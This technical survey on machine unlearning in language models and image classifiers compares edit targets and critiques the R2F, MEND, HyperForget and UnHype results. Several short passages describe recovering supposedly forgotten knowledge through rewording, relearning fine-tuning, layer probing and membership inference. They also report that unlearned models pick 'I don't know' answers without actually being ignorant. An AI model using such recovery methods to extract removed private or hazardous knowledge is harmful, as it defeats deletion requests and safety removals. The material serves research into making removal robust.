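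Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. When they trained a model to forget 5 percent of the authors, it briefly became more like a model retrained without them, then less like it. Its usefulness on other questions dropped to zero, and it produced gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), slows this process but doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

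If an edit has no target, the probability it takes from the old answer can move to any other output. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, with "I don't know" as option E. Models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO chose option E very often, but they did so at a similar rate when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. This suggests that the models were not choosing it to admit ignorance. With the options in random order, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

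An editor network could have the same problem during training. If it found edits with $\tilde{u} \cdot v = 0$ for the unrelated inputs $v$, it could keep enlarging $\tilde{\delta}$ to reduce $\log p(y \mid x)$ without increasing the locality loss. *PURGE* (2026), an unlearning method for classifiers, caps the loss at $\log K$, the loss from guessing evenly among $K$ classes, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes. The cap still allows the model to put all the remaining probability on one wrong class.

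### Choosing an output to aim for

A model that never learned a fact is the natural standard for judging a target, but such a model can invent answers. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model on 90 percent of TOFU's authors and asked it about the rest. GPT-4o classified 74 percent of its answers as hallucinations, or plausible inventions. For example, the model described one author's father, a civil engineer in the data, as a renowned makeup artist.

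Li and colleagues assume instead that a model without the knowledge would reply that it lacks it, as developers usually train chat models to do. TOFU's model also started as a chat model, but further training on 3,600 confident answers about authors may have taught it to answer even without the knowledge. The standard for forgetting therefore depends on how the developer otherwise trained the model.

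A **refusal**, such as "I don't know", is the easiest target to explain to users, but much of the knowledge can survive, as with Jin and colleagues' rejection tuning. Yuan and colleagues found that refusal training had little effect on the probability of the original answers, and that refusals spread to similar questions. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about 20 real people while continuing to train it on correct answers about others. Its combined score on a third group, whom it was supposed to remember, fell from 0.61 to zero. The score was 0.53 when they used a loss that ranked the correct answer above a refusal on the retained questions.

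Refusals may also disappear when a user asks again. Gu, Du and colleagues added refusal training to a model already unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. The resulting model refused 63 percent of questions the first time they were asked, but only 26 percent both times.

Even consistent refusals can reveal what a model was made to forget. If a model answers questions about 180 authors and declines them for 20, anyone who asks about all 200 can list the 20. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker may infer what a developer chose to unlearn even when none of the knowledge is retrievable. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found traces of unlearning in both behavior and internal activity in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*. This exposure matters more for a private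 person's deletion request than for a weapons recipe, which users expect a model to refuse anyway.

Existing editors work best when the target is a **wrong answer**, because the edit is an ordinary replacement. The model learns a falsehood, and a questioner gets no hint that anything is missing. The TOFU model behaves similarly, but its invented answers could vary between training runs, whereas an edit specifies one invented answer. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested wrong answers only for comparison, since nobody wants false answers to sensitive questions in practice. Yuan and colleagues add that people might have to publish the true facts about themselves to correct the invented ones.

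Patil and colleagues also used a meaningless token, the word "dummy", which worked better with ROME than "I don't know". The model learns to produce one fixed word, which makes success easy to check. The word hides the old answer but makes the edit obvious, because a model that had never learned the fact would not normally answer "dummy".

When a classifier has two classes, excluding the old label leaves only the other one, so the edit's target is the **reversed label**. Researchers have tested MEND with reversed labels. The edit teaches the model the opposite of what it knew, so anyone who knows about the reversal can recover the original label by flipping the model's answer.

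A reversed label can also be further from the retrained model's prediction than the original label was. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, retrained an image classifier without a random tenth of its training images. It still classified about 94 percent of those images correctly, because it had trained on many similar ones. Giving the forgotten images random labels produced a model that differed from the retrained one by an average of 18.3 percentage points across four measures. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses gentler targets for classifiers. For some images, the target is a blend of the old prediction and equal probabilities for every class. For images near a class boundary, it is the typical prediction for the most similar class that the model keeps.

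The last option is a **flatter probability distribution**, in which the model becomes unsure instead of switching to another answer. If $U$ spreads probability evenly over $C$ outputs and $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction $p$ is, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log C - H(p).$$

This loss lies between zero and $\log C$ and reaches zero when the prediction is uniform, so unlike gradient ascent, it has a stopping point. Khosrowshahli and colleagues' versions with a uniform target came within 2.5 to 3.2 points of the retrained classifier. Yuan and colleagues applied the loss to every token about their 20 real people. Their model scored 0.49 on other people, compared with 0.24 for a model trained with gradient ascent and the same training on retained answers, and it also forgot slightly more than that model.

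A questioner who gets noise can tell that something is missing, but not what it was. But if the old answer remains slightly more probable than the alternatives, software that always picks the most probable token will still print it. Traces of the answer can also remain in earlier layers, so Patil and colleagues flattened the predictions they could read from several layers of GPT-J. On one set of facts, an attacker with 20 guesses could then recover 1.7 percent of the old answers from those layers, compared with 37 percent with the "dummy" target. An attacker who reworded the question could still recover 28 percent of the old answers.

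A model without the fact would still expect an occupation after "her father worked as a", so a flat distribution is also unrealistic. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) therefore flattens the predictions only for the tokens that carry the knowledge. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) flattens the most likely candidates together, so that the model can't switch to a synonym. Khosrowshahli and colleagues replaced the flat distribution with a more realistic target, the classifier's average prediction on images it had never seen. This brought the classifier slightly closer to the retrained model when it had to forget a tenth of the data (a gap of 2.2 points instead of 2.5, with their better optimizer), but left it further from the retrained model when it had to forget half (9.2 instead of 6.8).

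### A test with three targets

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared targets directly. They started with a Llama-2-7B model that knew all of TOFU's invented authors and made an edit for each of the 400 questions about a tenth of them. Each question had three possible targets:

- **Dummy:** the word "dummy".
- **Incorrect:** a false answer from TOFU with the same sentence pattern as the true one. For a question about a leadership book by the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it named an invented cookery book.
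- **Avoidant:** a reply written by GPT-4 that acknowledges the topic but doesn't answer. For the same question, it professed ignorance and offered *Pride and Prejudice* instead.

They tried these targets with ROME, WISE and IKE. WISE stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the main weights unchanged. IKE changes no weights and instead puts examples of the new answer in the prompt.

The forget-quality score uses a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of a reference model trained only on the 90 percent of the data that is not to be forgotten. A p-value above 0.05 means the test did not detect a difference. Model utility combines accuracy and related measures on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. The reference model's utility is 0.61.

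| Forget quality / model utility | ROME | WISE | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0.12 / 0.15 | under 0.001 / 0.61 | under 0.001 / 0.34 |
| Incorrect | no score | under 0.001 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.47 |
| Avoidant | no score | under 0.001 / 0.61 | under 0.001 / 0.45 |

Two of the nine combinations passed the forgetting test, but neither is good evidence of removal. ROME with "dummy" as the target badly damaged the model. When asked which genre one author writes in, the model just repeated "dummy", and it lost most of what it knew about the authors it should have remembered. IKE passed with incorrect answers as the target, but the original weights still contain every fact. The incorrect target is also one of the wrong answers used to compute the truth ratio, so making it more likely changes the score directly.

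WISE's high utility is misleading too, because the software did not apply its edits when the model wrote free text. The model therefore kept giving the true answers about the authors it was meant to forget.

Hossain and Kagal's four gradient-based baselines all scored under 0.001 on forget quality. Gradient ascent and a variant with a KL penalty scored zero on utility, while gradient difference and training toward "I don't know" scored 0.59 and 0.54.

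ROME's results depended heavily on the target. It produced the requested output for 98.5 percent of the "dummy" edits, 9 percent of the avoidant ones and 5 percent of the incorrect ones. With the two sentence-length targets, the model produced gibberish or nothing for many questions, which is why those cells have no score. Since "dummy" is a single word, the experiment can't separate the effect of a target's meaning from that of its length. The number of edits probably contributed as well, because applying many ROME edits in a row tends to degrade a model.

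Hossain and Kagal mention MEND as related work but did not test any editor networks. Their results show that the choice of target can determine whether an edit works, but an editor trained on long refusals might handle them better than ROME did.

### Training an editor to remove

Working out how to adapt MEND for removal is a matter of reasoning from these results, and the design below is untested.

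The editor's input would have to change, because MEND receives the gradient for the new answer and a removal request contains only the old answer. If MEND received the gradient for the old answer instead, its first edits would strengthen the fact unless the step size $\alpha$ started out negative, since an untrained MEND editor takes an ordinary fine-tuning step.

The loss for success would then compare the edited model with a reference model that never learned the fact:

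$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_{\tilde{\theta}}(\cdot \mid x')\right)\right].$$

The probes $x'$ should include rewordings, fill-in-the-blank prompts and reversed questions, such as asking which books King wrote. The loss is zero when the two models agree, so editing further would not lower it.

Invented facts make such a reference practical to train. A developer could train one copy of the base model on facts about two groups of fictional authors, and a second copy on only one of the groups. The editor would be trained to make the first copy forget one author at a time from the group that the second copy was not trained on, with the second copy supplying $p_{\text{ref}}$. The edited model should still give the same answers about the other authors in that group, which are the closely related questions that MEND's random inputs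 rarely include. It is uncertain whether the editor would then work on real facts from pretraining, especially since the editor in *PropMEND* did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of facts.

A developer who prefers refusals could keep them as the target and add Yuan and colleagues' ranking loss on the related questions. To discourage relearning, the developer could also fine-tune the model briefly after each trial edit during training and penalize the return of the old answer. Differentiating exactly through those fine-tuning steps would require the second derivatives that MEND was designed to avoid.

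### Why a skill is harder to specify

A fact usually has one answer and a manageable number of wordings, but it is unclear which of its consequences should be forgotten with it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

A skill lets a model answer questions that nobody has written down. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a model that learns to refuse 400 of them may still be able to work out the rest. Exploits for security holes are even harder to list. Many programs can exploit the same hole, so there is no single answer $y$ to make less likely, and the forget set won't include holes that are discovered later.

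Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. After unlearning, the model might fail every problem in that data and still be better at mathematics because of that training. They recommend testing the model on new problems of the same kind and comparing it with one that was never trained on the data.

Each training example for an editor network would have to cover a whole skill. The editor would receive a few demonstrations of the skill, and the losses would use other problems that require it, as well as problems that require neighboring skills the edit should preserve. Fact collections such as zsRE contain thousands of examples, but there is no comparable collection of cleanly separated skills.

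An edit can be specified as a change to the model's internal activity, which removes the need for question-and-answer pairs. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set toward a random direction. ReVa, which Gu, Du and colleagues built on top of RMU, pushes it toward a direction taken from 20 prompts that the model already refused. The resulting model refused 61 percent of the biology questions the first time and 45 percent both times, a clear improvement on refusal training. These methods can use ordinary text about a subject, but somebody still has to choose that text, and the choice determines how much of the skill the edit affects.

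## Reconstructing the unlearning gradient from a small adapter

MEND computes and then modifies the fine-tuning gradient for every matrix it edits. Computing a gradient only for a small LoRA adapter takes much less memory, but it captures only a fraction of the full gradient. *Recover-to-Forget* (R2F; Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the rest by training a network, the gradient decoder, to predict the full model's gradient from the adapter's. It then takes one step along the prediction to make the model forget. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested R2F on unlearning benchmarks, but each step moves the model toward a substitute answer, so the results are evidence about replacing an output more than about removing what produced it.

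### From a question to a weight edit

One of the paper's examples is a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France. R2F first uses small language models such as T5 and BART to reword the question, and a filter discards versions whose meaning differs too much from the original. R2F uses five wordings by default. One of the paper's sample rewordings, "Paris is the capital of which country?", is a poor choice because its answer is France rather than Paris.

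The request also needs an unlearning label, another name for the edit target. The label can be a false answer, such as "Rome", or a softened target that makes the model less confident. Liu, Chen and colleagues don't specify which kind they used in their experiments.

For each wording $x_i$, R2F computes the gradient of the loss on the label $y_{\text{tar}}$, but only for the adapter's two matrices, $A$ and $B$. It averages the results over the $N$ wordings:

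$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{A,B}\,L(x_i, y_{\text{tar}}).$$

The decoder $f_\phi$ turns this average into a predicted gradient for the full model, and R2F takes one step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta f_\phi(\bar{g}).$$

On a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, R2F took 2.9 seconds and 2,200 megabytes of memory per request, compared with 5.8 seconds and 14,500 megabytes for the full gradient. These figures exclude the one-time training of the decoder. A gradient for all 7 billion weights takes up about 14,000 megabytes at two bytes per number, which is more memory than R2F used, so R2F must either generate the gradient in pieces or cover only some of the matrices.

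Computing an adapter's gradient requires backpropagation through the frozen layers, as the R2F team acknowledges in *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). R2F therefore needs access to the target model's internals, and someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it. This conflicts with the R2F abstract, which suggests that the method avoids backpropagation through the full model and suits black-box models.

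### What the adapter's gradient leaves out

If the adapter's product is $BA$ and $G$ is the full gradient for the frozen matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_B L = GA^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top G.$$

These two gradients have far fewer entries than $G$. Half of those entries are usually zero at first, because a new adapter normally starts with $B = 0$ so that it doesn't change the model. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) therefore describes gradients at a fresh adapter as ill-defined, and its experiments train the adapter for 100 steps before measuring gradients. R2F's algorithm doesn't include this warm-up.

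The other half loses information unevenly. Since the full gradient for a single token is $\delta u^\top$, as in MEND,

$$\nabla_B L = \delta\,(Au)^\top.$$

The decoder can recover the direction of the backward signal $\delta$ from this. But with a rank-8 adapter on a matrix of width 4,096, its only information about the 4,096 entries of the layer's input $u$ is the eight entries of $Au$. It therefore has to guess most of $u$, which determines which other inputs the step affects. The eight entries also depend on the random starting values in $A$, which will generally differ between the decoder's training and its later use.

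A higher rank preserves more of the gradient. When Liu, Chen and colleagues raised the rank from 2 to 16, forgetting improved on all four benchmarks, and most of the gain came by rank 8 to 12. Performance on other tasks stayed almost flat on two benchmarks and fell slightly on the other two. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) explains that the rank an adapter needs depends on how concentrated the gradient is. If a few directions account for most of the gradient, a small rank can be enough, but a randomly initialized adapter may miss those directions.

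### Training the decoder on a smaller model

Training the decoder requires pairs of adapter gradients and full gradients. To avoid computing the full gradients on the target model, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected them from a proxy, a Mistral model with 3 billion weights, on about 1,000 examples. They trained the decoder to minimize the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pro}}}\left[\left\|f_\phi(g_{\text{LoRA}}(x)) - G_{\text{full}}(x)\right\|^2\right],$$

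where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pro}}$ is the distribution of proxy examples. This loss differs from MEND's in an important way. MEND's training tests the edited model's answers, so its editor can learn to improve on the gradient. R2F's decoder gets credit only for resembling the gradient. De Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which small weight changes had large effects on behavior, suggest that a small squared error is no guarantee of a good edit.

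A decoder trained to output gradients for a proxy model can't directly output them for a target model with a different shape. Llama 3.2 3B, another proxy in the experiments, has 28 layers of width 3,072, while its target, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers of width 4,096. The decoder would need some rule for pairing layers and resizing matrices, but the paper describes neither such a rule nor the decoder's architecture.

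The paper does give a bound on the decoder's error on the target model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}\left\|f_\phi - G^{\text{tar}}\right\| \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{pro}}\left\|f_\phi - G^{\text{pro}}\right\| + \mathrm{dis}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{pro}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}\left\|G^{\text{pro}} - G^{\text{tar}}\right\|.$$

The first term on the right is the decoder's error on the proxy. Because the decoder has only 1,000 training examples and such large outputs, this error could be much higher on new examples than on the training examples. The discrepancy term, $\mathrm{dis}$, accounts for differences between the proxy's data and the requests the decoder later receives. It could be large if, say, the training examples contain no questions about novelists and somebody asks the model to forget Stephen King.

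The last term is the difference between the two models' gradients for the same input, and it is probably the largest. It is undefined until the gradients are converted to the same shape. Even then, the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with their weights rearranges a model's gradient without changing its answers, and nothing makes two separately trained models share an order. If the two gradients have equal magnitude but unrelated directions, their difference is about 1.4 times as large as either one. A decoder that always predicted zero would have a smaller error, so the bound guarantees very little. Liu, Chen and colleagues report no measurements of any of the three terms.

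They do report how well forgetting worked on RWKU with different pairs of models:

| Forgetting success on RWKU (%) | Llama 3.2 3B as proxy | Mistral 3B as proxy | GPT2-Medium as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as target | 86.5 | 84.9 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B as target | 87.0 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT2-XL as target | 82.5 | 83.0 | 85.6 |

A proxy from the target's own family worked best, but a mismatched proxy did surprisingly well. GPT2-Medium is much smaller and older than Mistral 7B, and its MLPs lack the gating matrix that Mistral's have, so a decoder has no corresponding gradient to learn from. Yet using GPT2-Medium as the proxy for Mistral reached 83.8 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for Mistral's true gradient. Either the matching rule is very effective, or forgetting on this test doesn't depend much on an accurate reconstruction.

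### Results on four benchmarks

The main experiments used Mistral 7B. Forgetting success is the share of target prompts for which the model no longer gives the old answer, and utility is the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

| Forgetting success / utility (%) | RWKU | WMDP | MUSE | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, one wording | 84.7 / 91.1 | 82.3 / 90.4 | 79.6 / 89.5 | 83.1 / 91.0 |
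| LoRA only, one wording | 68.2 / 95.3 | 65.7 / 94.7 | 62.0 / 93.1 | 66.5 / 94.0 |
| LoRA only, several wordings | 74.9 / 94.8 | 71.5 / 94.2 | 69.2 / 92.8 | 73.8 / 93.7 |
| SCRUB | 81.3 / 88.6 | 77.1 / 87.2 | 75.9 / 86.8 | 78.0 / 87.9 |
| DeepCUT | 80.1 / 89.4 | 76.6 / 88.3 | 74.2 / 87.9 | 76.3 / 88.6 |
| SKU | 76.2 / 92.0 | 73.3 / 91.5 | 70.0 / 90.1 | 74.5 / 90.4 |
| ECO | 69.5 / 93.9 | 64.8 / 94.1 | 61.5 / 91.3 | 65.2 / 92.2 |
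| R2F | 89.3 / 95.7 | 86.5 / 95.0 | 84.1 / 94.6 | 87.4 / 95.3 |

The paper describes SCRUB as a transform of the model's output scores, DeepCUT as contrastive training of the whole model, SKU as an edit to selected internal representations, and ECO as a perturbation added to the prompt. R2F has the best score on both measures in every column. The tables don't include gradient ascent or NPO, the usual baselines.

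The exact numbers warrant caution. SKU's success on RWKU is 76.2 percent here but 83.6 percent in *LUNE*, although both papers have the same authors, benchmark and target model. It is also unclear what the models had to forget. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe WMDP as sentence pairs from Wikipedia and MUSE as a test of removing personal information. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes WMDP as multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects and MUSE as collections of news and books, which fits MUSE's use of the Harry Potter novels.

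Scores of this kind can also overstate forgetting. Singh and colleagues tested a model on RWKU after unlearning with NPO, and it answered 24 percent of the direct questions correctly. The figure rose to 50 percent when they counted a fact as remembered if any of several rewordings or prompt formats produced the answer.

### The relearning test

Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small set of paraphrased target examples, then asked it the original questions again. R2F had the lowest recovered-knowledge score on every benchmark. It scored 18.3 percent on RWKU, 20.1 on WMDP, 22.5 on MUSE and 19.4 on WaterDrum, compared with 21.4, 23.6, 25.1 and 22.9 percent for the full-gradient method. They conclude that R2F removes knowledge more deeply and less reversibly.

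That conclusion doesn't take into account how much each model still knew before the attack. If the recovery score counts old answers in the same way as the success score, subtracting success from 100 gives the starting point:

| Old answers given on RWKU (%) | Before relearning | After relearning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, one wording | 15.3 | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| LoRA only, one wording | 31.8 | 38.9 | 7.1 |
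| LoRA only, several wordings | 25.1 | 30.3 | 5.2 |
| SCRUB | 18.7 | 26.5 | 7.8 |
| DeepCUT | 19.9 | 24.9 | 5.0 |
| SKU | 23.8 | 28.0 | 4.2 |
| ECO | 30.5 | 36.4 | 5.9 |
| R2F | 10.7 | 18.3 | 7.6 |

R2F regained more than every other method except SCRUB. It also regained more than the full-gradient method on the other three benchmarks, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Its final scores are low because it forgot more initially, so they are not evidence that what it forgot is harder to recover.

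The attack also seems to have been weak. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of a fact should teach it even to a model that never knew it, yet no method's score on RWKU rose by more than 8 points. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the attack's settings, but the appendix doesn't list them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), by comparison, specifies a learning rate, a batch size of 16 and up to 47 steps for its own attack. ECO leaves the weights unchanged, so they still hold all the knowledge, but its score after the attack was only 36.4 percent. The test therefore can't measure how much knowledge remains in the weights.

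### Why would an imitation beat the original?

R2F's forgetting scores are 4.2 to 4.6 points higher than the full-gradient baseline's, and its utility is higher by a similar amount. The decoder is trained only to imitate the full gradient, and a perfect decoder would give R2F the same weight edit as the full gradient for the same wordings, so the training objective doesn't explain the advantage.

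Paraphrase averaging is the obvious candidate to explain R2F's lead over the full-gradient baseline, because R2F used five wordings and the baseline used one. Using several wordings instead of one raised the LoRA baselines' forgetting scores by 6.7 points on RWKU, 5.8 on WMDP, 7.2 on MUSE and 7.3 on WaterDrum. With the same gains, the full-gradient method would reach 91.4 percent on RWKU and beat R2F on all four benchmarks. The gains might be smaller for a method that starts from a higher score, but three quarters of them would close the gap.

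However, paraphrase averaging doesn't explain the higher utility, since it lowered utility by 0.3 to 0.5 points in the LoRA baselines. The decoder's squared-error loss may explain part of it. When several full gradients are compatible with the same adapter gradient, the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average. A well-trained decoder would therefore leave out details it can't predict, and some of those may be quirks of one example that damage other behavior. An average is also usually smaller than the gradients in it, so R2F may be taking a smaller step. A smaller step alone would normally mean less forgetting, but combined with paraphrase averaging it could produce both more forgetting and higher utility.

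Other experiments suggest that neither paraphrases nor a decoder is essential for good scores. Singh and colleagues trained models to forget 100 historical facts, either for 10 passes over five paraphrases of each question or for 60 passes over the original question alone. After NPO, the models retained 6 percent of the facts with paraphrases and 3 percent without. Paraphrases may matter more for R2F, which takes only one step, whereas these models had many steps to generalize from one wording. In *LUNE*, ordinary LoRA training on false answers, with no decoder, succeeded on 88.5 percent of RWKU prompts, compared with 85.1 percent for training that updated all the weights, so restricting an update to an adapter can evidently improve results without any reconstruction.

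Liu, Chen and colleagues' paraphrase ablation varied the number of wordings from one to eight. As the number rose, R2F's forgetting improved almost steadily, with the largest gains on RWKU and WMDP, and its utility stayed level or improved slightly. This supports the averaging explanation, but the ablation varied the wordings only for R2F. The missing experiment would average the true full gradient over the same five wordings, which would take about 29 seconds per request at 5.8 seconds per gradient. If the result matched or beat R2F's 89.3 percent on RWKU, paraphrase averaging would be enough to explain R2F's higher forgetting score. If it stayed near 84.7 percent, the decoder would be doing more than imitating the full gradient.

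A fair comparison would also try several step sizes for each method. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) does something similar for gradient ascent. It plots forgetting against retained knowledge as the number of steps increases, so that a result doesn't depend on one arbitrary stopping point. Another control would test the decoder by giving it the adapter gradient from an unrelated question. If the model still forgot the capital of France, the reconstruction would not explain why R2F worked.

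## Generating weights from a description of what to forget

MEND and R2F both start from a gradient, but HyperForget and UnHype need only a description. HyperForget takes a target loss for each class of an image classifier, and UnHype takes text. Both were designed for forgetting, but neither works on language models.

### HyperForget: weights made to order

HyperForget uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. Researchers train one by adding noise to real pictures and teaching the network to recover the originals. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture by removing the noise in small steps, guided by a text prompt. In *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks*, Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) replaced the pictures with the weights of a small classifier and the prompt with a list of losses. Their proof of concept uses MNIST,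 a set of images of handwritten digits. To get a classifier that has forgotten the digit 2, the user requests a high loss on 2 and a low loss on the other nine digits.

The generator learns from checkpoints, which are copies of a classifier's weights saved at different points in its training. Lara Rangel and colleagues trained the classifier about 18,500 times, each time with fewer examples of some randomly chosen digits. This gave them classifiers that were good at some digits and bad at others. They saved 200 checkpoints per run, 3.7 million in total, and recorded each one's loss on each digit. To simplify the task, they assumed that nobody would ask to forget the digits 5 to 9 and looked for checkpoints that did well on all five of those digits.

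They built two versions of the generator. DiHyFo-1 takes in existing weights $\theta$, their present losses $\ell$ and the requested losses $\ell^*$, and outputs changed weights. Its training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\theta^* - G(\theta^*_t, \theta, \ell^*, \ell, t)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $\theta^*$ is a later checkpoint from the same run, $\theta^*_t$ is a noisy copy of it and $t$ is the noise level. Ordinary training mostly lowers losses, so the researchers also deleted some digits from the data partway through certain runs and saved checkpoints as the classifier forgot them. DiHyFo-2 takes in only the requested losses. Like R2F's decoder, both versions learn to imitate stored weights, and their training never tests how the resulting model behaves.

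Lara Rangel and colleagues compared the generated classifiers with ones that they retrained without the forgotten digits:

| Accuracy on the remaining digits (%) | DiHyFo-1 | DiHyFo-2 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget 2 | 90.7 | 73.7 | 91.9 |
| Forget 2, 3 and 4 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Forget 0 to 4 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.0 |

Every classifier in the table, generated or retrained, scored zero on the forgotten digits. Five of the six generated results are within 1.3 percentage points of retraining. The exception is DiHyFo-2 when asked to forget only the digit 2, where accuracy on the other digits fell to 0.74. This may be the hardest of the three requests, because the classifier still has to recognize 0, 1, 3 and 4, and many of the checkpoints were bad at those. A request to forget 0 to 4 leaves only the digits that the checkpoints handled well.

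The scores also come from selected samples. Lara Rangel and colleagues generated many sets of weights for each request, tested them and kept the ones that forgot and retained best. Unselected samples varied a lot. In a simpler experiment with four digits, they scored 24 samples from DiHyFo-2 on how closely the loss on the digit 2 followed the request. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always producing the average requested loss. Most samples scored above 0.7, but five scored below zero, and the worst scored −10.7.

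Zero accuracy on a forgotten digit is weak evidence of removal. A classifier's last layer adds a fixed number, the bias, to each digit's score. A very negative bias for 2 would stop the classifier from ever answering "2", even if the rest of the network could still tell a 2 from a 3. A membership test, which uses the classifier's confidence to guess whether the forgotten images were in its training data, gave mixed results. With all ten digits and only the digit 2 to forget, it flagged 37 percent of the forgotten images as training data for DiHyFo-1 and 33 percent for the retrained model. In the four-digit experiment, the figures were 63 and 42 percent. Lara Rangel and colleagues did not test whether a little fine-tuning would bring the forgotten digits back.

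The generator has about 61,000 times as many weights as the classifier whose weights it generates. It is a transformer with 12 layers of width 1,536, and a layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, so it has roughly 340 million in total. The classifier has seven hidden units and 5,575 weights. The ratio might be less extreme for a larger target, but the method would face other obstacles. The generator handles weights in groups of fewer than 1,536, so a language model with 8 billion weights would need more than 5 million groups. Collecting the checkpoints would also require training that language model thousands of times.

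Even on MNIST, the method doesn't save any training. A request can name any of five digits, alone or in combination, so there are only 31 possible requests. Retraining a classifier for each would take 31 runs, compared with about 18,500 to produce the checkpoints.

The generator also retains everything its classifiers forget. Anyone who has it can request a low loss on the digit 2 and get a classifier that recognizes it. Lara Rangel and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for uses that require strict privacy. A developer could still publish a generated classifier and keep the generator private, or delete it.

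### How UnHype avoids a library of examples

The hypernetwork in *UnHype* produces only a LoRA adapter and leaves the base model in place. The base models are Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1 [dev], two image generators with public weights. The hypernetwork's main input is a text embedding from CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as vectors and places related ones close together. In Stable Diffusion, the adapter changes the layers through which the text prompt influences the image.

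UnHype adapts a technique called Hypernet Fields, which trains a hypernetwork on the individual steps of an optimization and never needs the end result. This was meant to avoid the many training runs required by the more obvious method, which is to make a finished adapter for each concept by ordinary unlearning and then train the hypernetwork to reproduce those adapters. For 100 celebrities, making the adapters would take 100 separate runs.

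The first ingredient is a loss for forgetting one concept. An image generator works by predicting the noise in a noisy picture. Let $\epsilon(c)$ be the base model's prediction for the prompt $c$, such as "a cat", and let $c_m$ be a harmless replacement, such as "a forest". The target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(c_m) - \gamma\left(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(c_m)\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the target is the prediction for a forest, and a larger $\gamma$ pushes it further from the prediction for a cat. The task loss $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ is the squared difference between this target and the model's prediction for "a cat" with adapter $\theta$. Forgetting a cat therefore means drawing the replacement concept, here a forest, instead.

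Ordinary training of a single adapter would repeat the step $\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_s)$. UnHype's hypernetwork $H$ takes in the concept $c$ and a step number $s$, and it should output the adapter as it would be after $s$ such steps. Its removal loss is

$$L_{\text{remove}} = \left\|H(c, s+1) - H(c, s) + \eta\nabla L_{\text{task}}(H(c, s))\right\|^2.$$

Each training round picks a concept and a random step number. The hypernetwork generates the adapters for that step and the next, and the loss is zero if the difference between them equals the gradient step. This requires the gradient at the current adapter, which can be computed immediately from the base model, but it doesn't require a finished adapter for comparison.

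To see why this is enough, suppose the adapter is a single number $\theta$, the task loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2$ and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is $\theta - 4$, so each step should cover a tenth of the remaining distance to 4. If the hypernetwork outputs 0 at step 0, the removal loss requires 0.4 at step 1, 0.76 at step 2 and about 3.98 at step 50. The steps approach the best value, 4, even though it never appears in the training data. After training, the user sets $s$ to the last step and gets the final adapter directly.

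A second loss covers concepts that the model should keep:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|H(c_{\text{keep}}, s) - H(c_{\text{keep}}, 0)\right\|^2\right].$$

The adapter starts at zero at step 0, so keeping it the same at every later step means keeping it close to zero. An adapter of zero changes nothing, and the base model draws the picture as usual. (The formula alone would accept any constant adapter, so the result depends on that starting value.)

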